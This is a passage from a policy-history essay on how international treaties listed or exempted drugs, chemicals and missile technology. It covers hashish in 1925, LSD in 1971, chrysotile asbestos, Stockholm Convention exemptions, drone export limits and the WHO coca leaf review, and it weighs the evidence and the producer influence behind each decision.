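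Now suppose that hashish doubles the risk. The asylum admits 100 users and 50 non-users, so two thirds of the patients are users. But 50 of those users would have fallen ill anyway. The drug caused the other 50 cases, a third of the total.

To separate the two situations, a doctor needs to know how common the drug is outside the asylum. Let *u* be the share of users among the patients and *q* their share in the population that the asylum serves. If users and non-users are otherwise alike, the non-users show how much illness there would be without the drug. They make up 1 − *u* of the patients, so without the drug the users would have added *q*(1 − *u*)/(1 − *q*). Subtracting this from *u* gives the share of all cases that the drug caused:

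(*u* − *q*) / (1 − *q*)

Mills reports that one of El Guindy's colleagues claimed about 70% of the people in Egypt's asylums ate or smoked hashish. The meaning of that figure depends entirely on *q*.

| Hashish users in the population | Share of insanity due to hashish, if 70% of patients use it |
|---|---|
| 30% | 57% |
| 50% | 40% |
| 70% | None |
| 90% | Below zero: users fall ill less often than others |

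El Guindy's memorandum gives no figure for how many Egyptians used the drug. It includes an estimate of the total weight they consumed around 1909, but nobody can calculate the number of users from that without knowing how much each one took.

Few women used hashish, so comparing male and female patients could show how many cases it caused, but only if the two sexes would otherwise fall ill equally often. On that assumption, three male patients for every female one would mean that hashish had caused two cases in every four, or 50%, which is again within the range. El Guindy's own remark about Europe undermines the assumption. If European asylums held more women than men, and hashish had nothing to do with it, then the balance between the sexes varies for other reasons. Egyptian men may have drunk more alcohol than women, or their families may have been quicker to send them to an asylum.

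The British authorities in India had investigated the same question thirty years earlier, after temperance campaigners claimed in Parliament that hemp smokers were filling the country's asylums. The Indian Hemp Drugs Commission of 1893–94 concluded that the asylum statistics were untrustworthy. Its chapter on insanity, *Effects—Mental*, explains that people readily blamed the drug because someone intoxicated with hemp looks much like someone who is insane. The asylum superintendents were no better placed to judge, because they had met users only as patients, and the Commission thought they had generalised from "limited and one-sided experience".

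So the Commission's members visited every asylum in British India and checked the records of each patient whose illness in 1892 the asylum had blamed on hemp. The Commission explained that they also had a magistrate and a doctor look into each patient's past and family. They accepted 98 of the 222 cases, which was 7.3% of the year's 1,344 admissions, or 4.5% without the cases that had several possible causes. The Commission warned that it may have missed some cases, because the asylums had recorded no known cause for 42% of admissions. It also didn't compare users with non-users, so hemp was only a plausible factor in the 98 cases. The Commission did not find the drug harmless, but its figure is far below 30%.

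### How the listing got through

None of this came up in Geneva, although Britain and India both opposed the Egyptian proposal. Their delegates did not mention the Commission's report, according to the Transnational Institute, and none of the objections Willoughby records addressed the insanity figures.

The objections were about procedure and practicality. Malcolm Delevingne, for Britain, argued that hashish was not on the agenda and that the delegations most concerned lacked the information and instructions they needed. India's delegate, Clayton, had not known that the subject would come up. His government later offered to control exports but would not promise to restrict use at home, because the plant grew wild and had a place in social and religious customs. The French delegate, Bourgois, agreed with Delevingne about procedure but told the conference there was no doubt that hashish was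 very dangerous. He objected because France could not enforce a ban in the Congo.

A delegate who knew nothing about hashish heard one side describe a terrible danger and the other ask for more time. The Egyptian delegation supplied both background papers on the subject.

The American delegate, Porter, told the conference that the memorandum and his own knowledge had persuaded him to support Egypt, but that he also thought it a good time to "practise a little reciprocity". The United States was asking Egypt and Turkey for help against opium and coca, and this was a chance to help them in return. He added that, as he understood it, no government would lose revenue, which should make the matter easier to settle.

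A sub-committee proposed limiting hemp to medical and scientific use and banning the resin altogether. Of sixteen countries, only Britain, India and the Netherlands opposed this. But the conference weakened the proposal. Under the final text, exporters of hemp had to obtain a certificate from the importing government that the shipment was for medical or scientific use. Governments also had to stop exports of resin to countries that had banned it. They could still allow people to grow, sell and use cannabis within their own borders.

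This weaker rule is much easier to defend than the speech that led to it. A country that has banned a product can reasonably ask its neighbours not to ship it there without proving that the product causes insanity. The seizure figures were good evidence for that request, while the insanity figures mattered only for the wider, untested claim that hashish was as dangerous as opium everywhere.

The wider claim gained more acceptance in the years that followed. Britain and the Netherlands passed laws against cannabis in 1928, and Germany did so in 1929. All three went further than the treaty required, and the Transnational Institute finds no sign that cannabis was causing problems in those countries. A League sub-committee studied the drug in the 1930s. It finished in December 1939, fifteen years after the conference, and concluded that more research was necessary.

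Thin data can also be used to argue that a drug is safe. By 1926 the *New York Times* was citing an American military study from the Panama Canal Zone, in which 17 volunteers smoked marijuana under medical supervision. The investigators reported no medical evidence that the drug caused insanity. But if it caused a breakdown in one user out of every hundred, a study of 17 people would have an 84% chance of finding no cases (0.99¹⁷). Like El Guindy, reformers who cite such a study as proof of safety draw a conclusion that the data cannot support.

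### The assessment of 1935

A committee of pharmacologists at the Office International d'Hygiène Publique, a Paris health body that preceded WHO, eventually examined cannabis for the League's drug control system, but covered only a small part of the subject. Riboulet-Zemouli's *Cannabis amnesia* (2022) reconstructs the committee's work from archives that earlier historians had not used. Riboulet-Zemouli works for drug policy reform.

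The committee met on the subject in 1935 and 1938. It briefly reviewed five medicines, all sold by the American company Parke-Davis, and on that basis recommended international control of every medicine that contained cannabis. Until then, only pure extracts had been under control. Five products from one firm are a poor sample of the many cannabis medicines that doctors were prescribing around the world in the 1930s. They might have shown that a typical preparation could be abused, but only if the committee had some reason to think they were typical.

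Few governments applied the recommendation, and the episode dropped out of the official record after the war. It reappeared as evidence when WHO's experts reviewed cannabis between 2016 and 2019. People referred several times to an assessment from 1935, although nobody was clear about what it had covered or concluded. Riboulet-Zemouli argues that it does not deserve to be called a scientific assessment. That may be too harsh on the pharmacologists, who did at least look at real products. But the review covered only five medicines, and anyone who cited it as an assessment of cannabis as people smoked it had probably not read it.

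### Psychedelics, 1963 to 1971

By the 1960s the UN had a standing commission for drugs and a WHO expert committee to advise it. LSD and similar drugs still came under the strictest controls in a way that resembled the hemp case. Bergkvist, Barrett and colleagues (2026) traced the process through UN, Swedish and American archives in *Fear and Loathing in the United Nations*. They declare a stake in the subject, since the lead author is vice-president of the Swedish Network for Psychedelic Science and a grant from Norrsken Mind paid for the research.

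LSD entered the discussion in May 1963, when Jean Mabileau, the French chairman of the Commission on Narcotic Drugs, mentioned press reports that people were misusing it. Harvard had closed Timothy Leary's psychedelic research programme a few weeks earlier. Other delegates speculated that the drug might be worth watching, and then the American delegate changed the subject to glue sniffing.

The following year WHO's experts described irregular use of LSD as reaching "alarming proportions", but noted that the problem was still local. In late 1965 the commission asked for a special committee on barbiturates, amphetamines and tranquillisers, whose makers had the support of powerful governments. The committee's task did not include psychedelics. Mabileau became its co-chairman, and in April 1966 the French press campaigned heavily against LSD.

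In its September 1966 report, the committee was unsure how to control the drugs it had set out to study, but unanimous about LSD. It cited medical authorities and other sources for cases of permanent damage and death, and called for action with minimal delay. Bergkvist and colleagues could not find the evidence behind this passage, since the committee's background papers dealt only with sedatives and stimulants.

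That December, the committee's British rapporteur told the commission that the committee had assumed psychedelics were dangerous until somebody proved otherwise. At the same session, the delegate from Taiwan said that the whole world now recognised the dangers of LSD. The commission unanimously adopted the committee's resolution with small changes.

From then on, official language about LSD grew stronger without correspondingly stronger evidence. In 1967 the Economic and Social Council described LSD as a grave danger to the individual and society. All 72 governments that answered a UN survey on the planned treaty thought "very severe" controls appropriate. The International Narcotics Control Board wrote of "disastrous effects" without naming any or giving a source. Dependence is normally central to drug control, but Bergkvist and colleagues found only one claim about it in the preparatory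 papers, from a Soviet delegate who put LSD on a level with heroin. Mescaline, psilocybin and DMT hardly came up. Governments put them in the strictest schedule along with LSD in 1971, and later committees could use all four as a standard for new drugs under the likeness test.

No one with money at stake opposed control. Sandoz, the Swiss company that had developed LSD, no longer held a patent on it and had stopped making it by 1965. The plants that contain psilocybin or mescaline were hard to patent. Governments that fought hard to keep amphetamines out of the treaty had no comparable LSD industry to protect. The American delegation noted in 1971 that many delegations had endorsed control with little scrutiny.

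But there were grounds for concern. In 1967 the researchers Smart and Bateman reviewed the reports of bad reactions to LSD. They listed prolonged psychosis, drug experiences that recurred long after the dose and, less often, suicide and convulsions. They counted eleven suicides in the international literature, though they found it hard to establish that LSD had caused them. In 1970 WHO's experts described psychotic or depressive episodes that could last for weeks. However, about thirty researchers who met in the United States in September 1967 found minimal evidence of lasting psychological damage from repeated use, and complained that exaggerated press stories were hindering sensible research.

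Bergkvist and colleagues conclude that the claims of a public health danger were inconsistent and often unsubstantiated. That is a fair account of what the UN bodies wrote, but less fair as an account of medical knowledge at the time. A careful official could have used the 1967 review to write a respectable case for control. The case would have been that a powerful drug was spreading among young people and sometimes caused serious psychiatric reactions, though nobody had measured how often.

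### What separates precaution from a pretence of proof

As the previous section showed, governments can sensibly list a drug without proof of harm if there is even a small chance that it is seriously harmful and a needless ban would do little damage. In 1966 a ban on LSD seemed likely to do little damage, because Sandoz had stopped making it and most delegates saw no medical use for it. It could therefore have been reasonable for the committee to act on the assumption that LSD was dangerous.

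The rapporteur described an assumption, and within months officials were presenting it as a finding in resolutions. This kind of change is probably the most useful sign to look for in a listing file, because an outsider can check for it without knowing any pharmacology. They can put the documents in date order and look for new evidence each time the wording became more certain. If there was none, officials were most likely quoting one another.

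A related check is to trace each number and named harm to whoever first recorded it. In the hemp case, the source behind a speech was an English asylum doctor with poor Arabic. With LSD, it was a committee whose papers were about other drugs. Tracing sources also shows when apparent agreement is only repetition, since a figure that appears in ten reports may rest on one observation. For any figure of the kind El Guindy used, the next question is how common use of the drug is among people who are well.

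A unanimous vote is a poor guide to whether the data were thin. The votes on LSD were unanimous, but the votes on synthetic opioids in March 2026 were nearly unanimous too, and they followed a full WHO review. It matters more whether anyone had both the knowledge and a reason to dispute the evidence before the vote. A manufacturer will often dispute it out of self-interest. Where there is no manufacturer, and no revenue for a finance ministry to defend, weak figures can go unexamined. Porter counted the absence of financial interests as an advantage, and it did make agreement easier, but it also made it harder to test El Guindy's claims.

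Haste is also somewhat suspect, particularly when it cuts off an inquiry already under way. Egyptians had used hashish for centuries, and the government had forbidden its cultivation in 1884, so waiting for the League's 1925 session would have done little harm. The argument for speed was better with LSD, which was new and spreading, but more than four years passed between the committee's urgent report and the conference that adopted the treaty in 1971. That was ample time for a proper review of the harms, with whatever temporary controls governments thought necessary in the meantime.

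Experts acting out of honest precaution state in the record how uncertain they are and why waiting would be worse. They choose controls that fit the risk they can describe and arrange for somebody to collect the missing evidence. The Stockholm Convention's committee did some of this for Dechlorane Plus when it admitted that its toxicity data were limited and asked a working group to keep looking.

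The treatment of psychedelics is hardest to defend at that last step. If a drug counts as dangerous until research shows otherwise, the research has to remain possible. Yet the Soviet Union and others wanted to ban all human trials of LSD. A Bulgarian delegate objected that easing the rules on trials would amount to admitting that the drugs had therapeutic uses. The United States, Canada, Switzerland and several other countries replied that only human studies could establish either the risks or the benefits. The final treaty allowed scientific and "very limited" medical use.

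Both the listing and stricter trial standards have hindered research. After the thalidomide scandal of the early 1960s, regulators began to demand double-blind trials, in which neither patient nor doctor knows who has received the drug. These are difficult to run with a substance whose effects are so obvious. According to Bergkvist and colleagues, the European Medicines Agency has recently indicated that the 1971 classification still creates legal barriers to studies. A ban based on thin data therefore slows the research that could show whether the ban was needed, and the 1971 convention sets no deadline for reviewing it.

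## Recognising a standard raised or emptied by producers

No manufacturer defended LSD when governments drew up the 1971 convention, but the makers of amphetamines and barbiturates had allies in government. Producers' objections are often useful, because a company may know better than any committee what its product does and who would suffer without it. A commercial motive therefore does not show that an objection is wrong.

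A better test is whether objectors can say what would end their objection, and whether they drop it once that condition is met. The condition might be a study, a milder schedule or an exemption for one use, as long as someone could realistically meet it. A producer or government that keeps objecting after its condition is met, or never names one, is probably protecting the product. Campaigners for controls should likewise be able to say what evidence would persuade them not to seek controls on an item.

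### A milder group for codeine

Governments created the first international drug schedules partly to settle a trade dispute. They met in Geneva in 1931 to limit the manufacture of drugs to what medicine needed. *The global political economy of scheduling* (McAllister, 2004) recounts that the draft treaty would have divided the legal market among the main manufacturing countries. Those countries could not agree on their shares, so delegates decided instead to track drugs from harvest to pharmacy.

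Many supporters of strict control wanted the same tracking rules for every drug. German companies made most of the world's codeine, a weaker relative of morphine, and Germany badly needed the foreign currency. Its delegation refused to sign unless codeine got easier terms. The delegation argued on medical grounds that if both drugs required the same paperwork, doctors would have less reason to choose codeine, which was less addictive than morphine.

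The delegates settled on two groups. Group I held morphine, heroin, cocaine and their relatives. Group II held codeine and a similar drug, ethylmorphine. Governments did not have to report retail sales of the Group II drugs or the distribution of ordinary medicines that contained codeine. The bargain is visible in the treaty's entry for Group I, which names the two drugs as exceptions. A named exemption like this is a good reason to find out who makes the product.

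Germany passes the test whatever its motive, because it said what it wanted, the concession went no further than its medical argument supported, and codeine is less addictive than morphine.

Sinha (2001), in *The History and Development of the Leading International Drug Control Conventions*, a study for the Canadian Senate, describes the negotiation of the first opium treaty at The Hague. Germany had the controls on manufactured drugs reduced to a duty to use "best endeavours". It then refused to sign unless the treaty took effect only after every country had ratified it, which took almost a decade. Germany ratified only because the peace treaty of 1919 required it. Britain had commercial reasons for wanting the controls. It hoped to draw attention away from Indian opium and to help British firms compete with German ones.

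After 1931, companies could gain from the schedules as well as lose. A firm could expect to sell more of a painkiller if it was in a less strictly controlled group than a rival's. According to McAllister, manufacturers began to lobby the medical authorities that advised on scheduling. They sent promotional material, criticised competitors' products and supplied helpful legal interpretations. In many Western countries, drug companies also paid much of the cost of enforcing the rules at home, and officials listened to them sympathetically in return.

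The schedules also influenced research. Companies, scientists and regulators sought, above all, a painkiller as strong as morphine that would escape control altogether. In most countries, support for research on the causes and treatment of addiction declined.

### Twenty years of delay on amphetamines

The treaties before 1971 defined an addictive drug as one that acted like opiates or coca. Stimulants and sedatives act differently, so they could not count as addictive under this likeness test. The test therefore protected these new products and gave companies good reason to develop them.

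Scandinavian governments reported growing abuse of amphetamines in the early 1950s. Their own controls failed because neighbouring countries, above all West Germany, placed no significant limits on exports. Turkey and other opium-growing states supported international control, partly because they wanted Western industry to carry the kind of burden they already bore. The United States, Britain, West Germany, Japan and Switzerland kept amphetamines and barbiturates, a class of sedatives, out of the strict 1961 convention, and then stalled attempts in the Commission on Narcotic Drugs to add them one at a time.

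The manufacturers had a real medical case for lighter controls, but a much weaker one for two decades without any. Doctors prescribed these drugs to far more patients, and for many more conditions, than opiates. Rules written for opium could have kept useful medicines from people who needed them, and negotiators had to make finer distinctions among the new drugs. But delegates had already dealt with a similar problem in 1931 by creating a group with lighter controls.

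After drug abuse rose sharply in the 1960s, industrial governments finally agreed to negotiate. Many developing countries copied the international schedules into their own law, so the wording would also affect companies' sales abroad. McAllister writes that states with large pharmaceutical industries repeatedly weakened the text at the 1971 conference, over the objections of other delegations and many doctors and researchers.

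| Provision | Outcome in 1971 | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Derivatives of listed drugs (salts, esters, ethers and isomers) | Left out of the schedules | Close chemical variants escape control |
| Precursor chemicals | Proposal failed | Ingredients stay outside the treaty |
| Estimates of each country's medical need | Left out | Nobody can calculate a surplus |
| Reporting and trade controls | Weakened for some classes of drug | Officials see less of the trade |

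The missing estimates probably did the most to hide the problem. Suppose a country's patients need 10 tonnes of a sedative a year and its suppliers deliver 14. An international inspector can ask what happened to the other 4 tonnes only if there is an estimate on file to compare with the deliveries.

Administrative burden is a better defence for omitting estimates of need than medical access, because the new treaty covered many more medicines than the old ones. Medical access does not explain the omission, since these estimates are meant to secure the supply for patients.

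Sinha blames the weak treaty on the "overwhelming influence" of European and North American drug companies. McAllister, a historian at the US State Department writing in a personal capacity, also stresses that officials and doctors trusted drugs that Western scientists had developed, and thought of opium and cocaine as foreign. If so, some of them would have favoured lenient rules without any lobbying.

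An outsider can find this kind of dilution by comparing a new treaty with earlier ones. Estimates of need were central to earlier drug treaties, so their absence from a new one needed explaining. Supporters of control later repaired part of the damage by winning over reluctant governments and expanding the schedules, which was easier than renegotiating the treaty. Precursors were not covered until the 1988 convention.

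### Chrysotile and the rule of consensus

Producers do not need to weaken a standard if one friendly government can block a listing. The Rotterdam Convention, in force since 2004, covers international trade in hazardous chemicals and has 167 parties. Listing a chemical requires exporting countries to respect each importing country's decision on whether to accept it and to pass on information about its dangers, but does not ban it.

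Listing requires consensus. If each of the 167 parties independently had a 1% chance of objecting to a chemical, the chance that nobody objected would be 0.99¹⁶⁷, or about 19%. Under a three-quarters rule, with every party voting, blocking the listing would take 42 opponents.

Chrysotile, or white asbestos, is the longest-running case. The convention's scientific committee recommended listing it, and governments have agreed that it meets all the criteria but have never agreed to list it. In 2011, Canada, Ukraine, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Vietnam spoke against listing, while Australia, Chile and the European Union were among those in favour (Insurance Journal, 2011). A handful of countries blocked it again at the eighth conference in 2017 (Chemistry World, *Chrysotile will not be added to Rotterdam Convention's list of hazardous substances*).

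The industry usually defends chrysotile by saying that it makes cheap roofing and pipes, that substitutes cost more, and that careful handling makes it safe. Thomas Kraus, a specialist in occupational medicine who has advised WHO, told Chemistry World that all types of asbestos are harmful. Even if the industry were right about cost and handling, a country that wanted cheap roofing could still import chrysotile after a listing. The industry's objection to listing makes more sense as a fear that well-informed buyers will refuse to import it.

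Canada's record suggests that a country's opposition to listing chrysotile ends when its mining does. Canada was still mining chrysotile when it objected in 2011, and it dropped its opposition in 2012, after its last mines had stopped work. The medical evidence had not changed much in that year.

In 2023 a group of governments tried to get round the veto by proposing a new annex for chemicals that had failed to win consensus. The annex would have bound only the countries that ratified it. The amendment needed three quarters of the votes and fell just short. *UN Convention Defiled*, an account by the campaign group International Ban Asbestos Secretariat, says the countries that had blocked chrysotile joined 15 others to defeat it. An American official, attending as an observer, warned of "a troubling precedent" and wanted more effort to secure consensus. That position has some merit, because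 customs officers in a country that opposed a listing may not enforce it strictly.

The latest attempt, in Geneva in May 2025, also failed. Governments listed two pesticide entries and left out eight other candidates, including chrysotile. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 28 April* (2025) shows an odd result for chlorpyrifos. At the same series of meetings, governments agreed to eliminate it, with exemptions, under the Stockholm Convention, but could not agree to put its trade under the Rotterdam Convention's consent procedure. The treaties have different members, but the voting rules probably matter more, since Stockholm allows a three-quarters vote when consensus fails.

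Some objections under the Rotterdam Convention are sound. A listing starts from national bans or restrictions, which must rest on an evaluation of risks under local conditions. When CropLife International, which represents pesticide companies, opposed listing the weedkiller paraquat in 2025, it argued that Malaysia's ban did not rest on a risk evaluation and that Mozambique's rested only on a first-tier assessment, as the Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025) reported. Anyone with the two files can check both claims. The convention's experts apply the same standard. They found that many of the 35 national notices they reviewed at a later meeting fell short, often for this reason, according to IISD's *CRC-21 Advances Work on Pesticides Amid Evolving HHPs Governance Landscape*.

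But governments also blocked an older, narrower proposal on certain paraquat formulations that had already met the criteria. Uruguay and Venezuela opposed listing paraquat in 2025 because it would hinder trade, according to Down To Earth's *Rotterdam Convention deadlocked on chlorpyrifos as countries resist transparency*. Better risk evaluations would not resolve that objection.

### Exemptions that the experts did not review

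At the Stockholm conference of 2025, governments added exemptions that the expert committee had not recommended. A reader can measure the change by comparing the committee's recommended exemptions with those in the final decision.

UV-328, which protects plastics from sunlight, needed a second comparison because governments had already listed it in 2023. Two years later, Ethiopia proposed a new exemption for aircraft, and the conference agreed to one for sealant tape and adhesives. The conference had never reopened a listing in this way, and many delegates insisted that the decision must not become a precedent. Kenya's member later asked whether the expert committee would examine the exemption, and the chair replied that the conference had given the committee no mandate to.

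*New proposal to add exemptions for a banned hazardous chemical* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) includes an interview with Giulia Carlini, a lawyer with the Center for International Environmental Law, conducted while talks on the proposal were still under way. Carlini said she did not blame Ethiopia and that airlines' economic interests appeared to be behind the request. She also disputed the general claim that countries lack safer alternatives, saying the committee's discussions had shown that they exist. Her organisation opposed the exemption, and she offered no document connecting the exemption to an airline.

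Manufacturers have trouble finding out what is in their products. The European car makers' association told the committee that suppliers resist questions about some chlorinated paraffins because no law requires anyone to track them. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 29 September* (2025) records that Cameroon's member said the committee had ignored some requests for exemptions despite the evidence behind them, and that Finland's member recalled a case in which industry data never reached the evaluation. A late exemption may therefore correct a mistake by the experts.

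Whether an exemption does more good than harm depends on the exempted use's share of the pollution and of the cost of a ban. The earlier formula for the evidence threshold, *C*/(*C* + *eL*), gives a rough estimate of the effect. If missing a chemical's danger is nine times as bad as banning it needlessly, governments should list it when the probability of harm exceeds 10%. Exempting a use that accounts for 40% of the cost of a ban but only 2% of the pollution lowers that threshold to about 6%, which makes the listing easier to justify. If the same use causes 60% of the pollution, exempting it raises the threshold to about 14%. Telling these cases apart requires figures for the use in question.

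Makers of certain asthma and lung-disease inhalers supplied such figures in 2025. The inhalers rely on a chemical whose production involves a listed pollutant. The pharmaceutical industry's association told the committee that inhaler production used about 15 tonnes of the chemical a year and released an estimated total of less than 6 grams of the pollutant. It also described trials of replacement processes. These were the industry's own figures, and its representatives could not say how many companies made one type of inhaler. But the committee could question them, and it will review whether the exemption, which must end by 2036, is still needed.

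The UV-328 exemption cannot pass or fail the test in the same way, because nobody asked its supporters the equivalent questions in front of an expert committee. As a remedy, South Africa's observer suggested requiring anyone who wants an exemption to show that they have assessed several alternatives.

Some companies are now preparing much earlier. In 2026 Norway and the European Union nominated two flame retardants, and National Law Review's *Potential Listing of Flame Retardants DBDPE and TBPH in Stockholm Convention* advised manufacturers to consider whether they had data to support an exemption. If manufacturers bring such data to the committee, the system is working as it should.

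### The dispute over brominated dioxins

Nobody makes brominated dioxins and furans to sell. They form when people burn or recycle plastics that contain brominated flame retardants, and in some metal smelting. The parties that could lose from a listing are therefore recyclers, smelters, makers of flame retardants, and governments that would have to pay for monitoring.

Switzerland proposed listing the group, and in autumn 2025 the Stockholm Convention's committee considered a draft risk profile. Fifteen members supported adopting the draft while collecting more evidence, with the option to revise it later. The members from India, China and the Maldives found the evidence unconvincing, and India's member pointed out that the committee had deferred a decision on chlorpyrifos in a similar situation. The chair postponed the decision for a year instead of calling a vote.

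Scientists have studied only some of the variants, of which up to 4,200 are theoretically possible. The drafters filled gaps in the data by reasoning from the better-known chlorinated dioxins, a method called read-across. Austria's observer defended this, arguing that both kinds bind to the same receptor in the body. Little information came from Africa. Only variants with four to eight halogen atoms clearly met the test for persistence. An American observer proposed limiting the listing to variants with at least four, which would have answered part of the objection.

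Zambia's member, Nosiku Munyinda, more or less applied the test by asking the Indian and Chinese members what further information would satisfy them. India's Amit Raj pointed to the text of the convention. China's Xuezhi Xiao answered that nobody had studied whether the compounds cause cancer in people or ruled out a nearby source of the pollution.

The point about local sources is fair, because the risk profile has to show harm from pollution that has travelled a long way. Researchers can address it by sampling remote places. The demand for human cancer studies goes beyond the treaty, under which harm to either people or the environment is enough. Such studies could take decades, and it would be hard to separate the effects of brominated dioxins from those of the chlorinated ones in the same diet.

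Two other signs suggest that the objectors were raising the standard. Raj quoted studies that were neither in the draft nor discussed in the working group, and the chair ruled them out. Xiao argued that monitoring would be costly and add little, because existing controls on chlorinated dioxins also reduce brominated ones. He may be right, but cost belongs to the next stage of the review. He was correct, though, that the burden of proof lay with those who wanted to go ahead.

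The official summary makes the dispute hard to see. The BRS Secretariat (2025), which serves the convention, announced that the experts had agreed the compounds met all the criteria for persistent organic pollutants. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, the working group had failed to agree on two of those criteria, long-range transport and harm to human health. The Swiss drafter said only one member had disagreed, and only about human health.

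Campaigners blamed "a few individuals" for the delay. In IPEN's *Chemical review panel delays action highly toxic substances threatening health and environment*, a researcher said that eating one egg from near an electronic-waste site in Ghana would exceed the tolerable intake for a year. That is alarming for people who live there, but it doesn't show whether the pollution travels across oceans.

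Evidence compiled for the next meeting was more relevant. A UN report, summarised by the Emirati news agency WAM in *اجتماع أممي مرتقب في روما يبحث التأثيرات السلبية للملوثات العضوية الثابتة*, cited detections in pilot whales off the Faroe Islands, in seals and whales in the Baltic, and in Antarctic soil. The Baltic has plenty of industry on its shores, so the Faroese and Antarctic samples better answer Xiao's point. The report also warned that exposure through food, especially among young children, exceeded the European weekly limit.

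A revised risk profile was on the agenda for the committee's meeting in Rome from 21 to 25 September 2026, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *22nd Meeting of the Persistent Organic Pollutants Review Committee* (2026). Even if the committee adopts it, it must still assess costs and control measures, which it cannot finish before governments meet in April 2027. The 2025 deferral therefore pushed any listing back to 2029 at the earliest. IISD noted that the deferral also left the 2027 conference with no new chemicals to list, for the first time since 2009.

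### A new reading of the missile limits

Governments can also keep a limit unchanged but interpret it differently. The MQ-9 Reaper, a drone made by the American company General Atomics, easily exceeds the Missile Technology Control Regime's limits of 500 kilograms of payload and 300 kilometres of range, so members should normally refuse to export it.

In July 2020 the United States announced that it would treat drones with a top speed below 800 kilometres an hour, such as the Reaper, which flies at less than 500, as if they belonged to the regime's milder category, in which governments decide case by case. American diplomats had spent more than two years trying to persuade the other members to change the rules, which can only be done by consensus. In September 2025 the United States went further and began to review exports of large drones much as it reviews those of crewed military aircraft,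 which the regime does not cover.

Christopher Ford, the American official who defended the 2020 policy, had a reasonable case that the old benchmark was out of date. A slow, reusable drone with a pilot on the ground is more like an aircraft than a ballistic missile. American refusals to sell armed drones had not kept them out of the Middle East, because China, which is not a member of the Missile Technology Control Regime, sold them there. The refusals were losing manufacturers orders without making anyone noticeably safer.

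Speed is a doubtful measure of a drone's danger. Russia has struck Ukrainian cities with Iranian-designed attack drones that fly at less than 200 kilometres an hour. These drones carry far less than 500 kilograms, but they show that a slow drone can still reach its target.

The United States said that a change to the rules of the Missile Technology Control Regime would satisfy it. When the other members did not agree, it applied its own interpretation. This broke no treaty, since the regime is voluntary and leaves licensing to each government. But it gives every other member an excuse to reinterpret a limit that hampers its own exporters. The regime's text still contains the figures of 500 kilograms and 300 kilometres, so anyone looking for the change has to compare American licensing policy before and after 2020.

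## Reviewing an old listing: coca leaf and cannabis

Governments sometimes keep a listing after the original reason for it no longer holds. In the 1950s WHO's experts judged that chewing coca leaf was a form of addiction, and the 1961 drug convention put the leaf in Schedule I alongside cocaine. In December 2025 WHO advised keeping the leaf there, although researchers it had hired found little sign of addiction or harm. The main reason it gave was that people can easily make cocaine from the leaf.

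Millions of people in Bolivia, Peru and Colombia chew coca leaves or drink them as tea. Jelsma (2026), in *The World Health Organization coca review*, compares the effect to that of coffee.

### From habit to addiction

Peruvian doctors disagreed about whether chewing coca leaf was harmful, and in 1947 Peru asked the United Nations to study it. A UN Commission of Enquiry on the Coca Leaf briefly visited Peru and Bolivia and reported in May 1950. Its chairman, H. B. Fonda, was a vice-president of the American Pharmaceutical Association. Bolivia's *World Health Organization Critical Review of the Coca Leaf*, the dossier supporting its 2023 request for a review, quotes an interview that Fonda gave a Lima newspaper on arrival. He blamed chewing for "racial degeneration" and added, "Our studies will confirm the certainty of our assertions."

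Even so, the commission found chewing to be a habit rather than an addiction and saw no withdrawal symptoms. But it blamed the leaf for malnutrition and poor work, and wanted governments to suppress chewing within fifteen years, as Walsh and Jelsma recount in *The UN Coca Leaf Review and Indigenous Peoples’ Rights*. A Peruvian national commission disputed many of these conclusions, and in December 1950 Peru and Bolivia asked for a serious scientific study.

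WHO's expert committee took up coca chewing in 1952 without the study that Peru and Bolivia wanted. Its secretary, Pablo Osvaldo Wolff, had compiled the UN commission's bibliography, and in a 1949 lecture he had described coca chewers as lazy and prone to lying. The committee ruled that chewing must be "defined and treated as an addiction", even if some features of addiction were occasionally missing. In 1954 it called chewing a form of cocainism, citing evidence that chewers absorb some cocaine. The official term had changed from habit to addiction to cocainism within four years, and nobody had yet done the study. The 1961 convention then gave governments 25 years to abolish chewing.

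Some South American governments, as well as foreign experts, disapproved of coca chewing. Colombia had called for international action against it in 1939. Bolivia is now trying to undo the listing, but its government once shared the reasoning behind it. In the 1960s its health minister, Guillermo Jáuregui Guachalla, said the government considered the habit the most striking sign of rural underdevelopment, according to UNODC's *Consultative group on coca leaf problems*.

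### What the researchers found

WHO's experts looked at coca again in 1992, at Bolivia's prompting. They decided that the leaf did not need a full review and that it belonged in Schedule I because "cocaine is readily extractable from the leaf". According to Bolivia, extraction had played little or no part in the rulings of the 1950s.

The same experts did want research on traditional use. A project run by WHO and a UN crime research institute included three case studies of coca chewing, and in 1995 its researchers reported that traditional use appeared not to harm health. At that year's World Health Assembly, the American delegate threatened to suspend funding unless WHO dissociated itself from the conclusions. The delegate also said that the study was neither extensive nor objective and needed peer review. The request for peer review was fair, but the parties never agreed on who should do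 it, and WHO never published the study.

In June 2023 Bolivia used its right as a party to the treaty to demand a critical review of coca leaf. Colombia backed the demand a year later. WHO issued an open call for researchers, and four teams spent more than a year reviewing the literature. Their 126-page draft, *Coca leaf* (WHO Expert Committee on Drug Dependence, 2025), covers topics from the plant's chemistry to its trafficking.

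The teams found no "clinically meaningful public health harms" from using coca leaf and no record of a fatal overdose. Parkinson (2026) reports in *The WHO says coca leaf isn’t very harmful* that studies of dependence had found no tolerance, withdrawal or compulsive use, and described chewing as easy to give up. The teams did find substantial harm from efforts to suppress the crop. Their evidence included research that linked aerial spraying with miscarriages and with skin and breathing complaints.

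The evidence on the leaf itself was thinner than these findings suggest. The few studies of dependence were mostly ethnographic, meaning that researchers observed and interviewed users rather than running trials. High-dose extracts may act like cocaine in animals. Busby reports in *Coca Prohibition Is More Harmful Than The Plant Itself* that the teams also noted a scarcity of well-designed clinical studies. Millions of people use the leaf daily, so a common and serious harm would be hard to miss, but one that is rare or slow to develop could easily go unnoticed.

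### The recommendation

Fourteen experts in pharmacology, toxicology, psychiatry and drug dependence met in October 2025 to judge the draft. They also had questionnaire answers from 91 countries and heard statements at a public session, which CND Blog's *48th meeting of the WHO Expert Committee on Drug Dependence (ECDD)* (2025) summarises. Bolivia asked to remove coca leaf from Schedule I. Peru, which also grows coca, wanted the controls to stay until science had proved the leaf harmless. France opposed a change, citing a lack of data.

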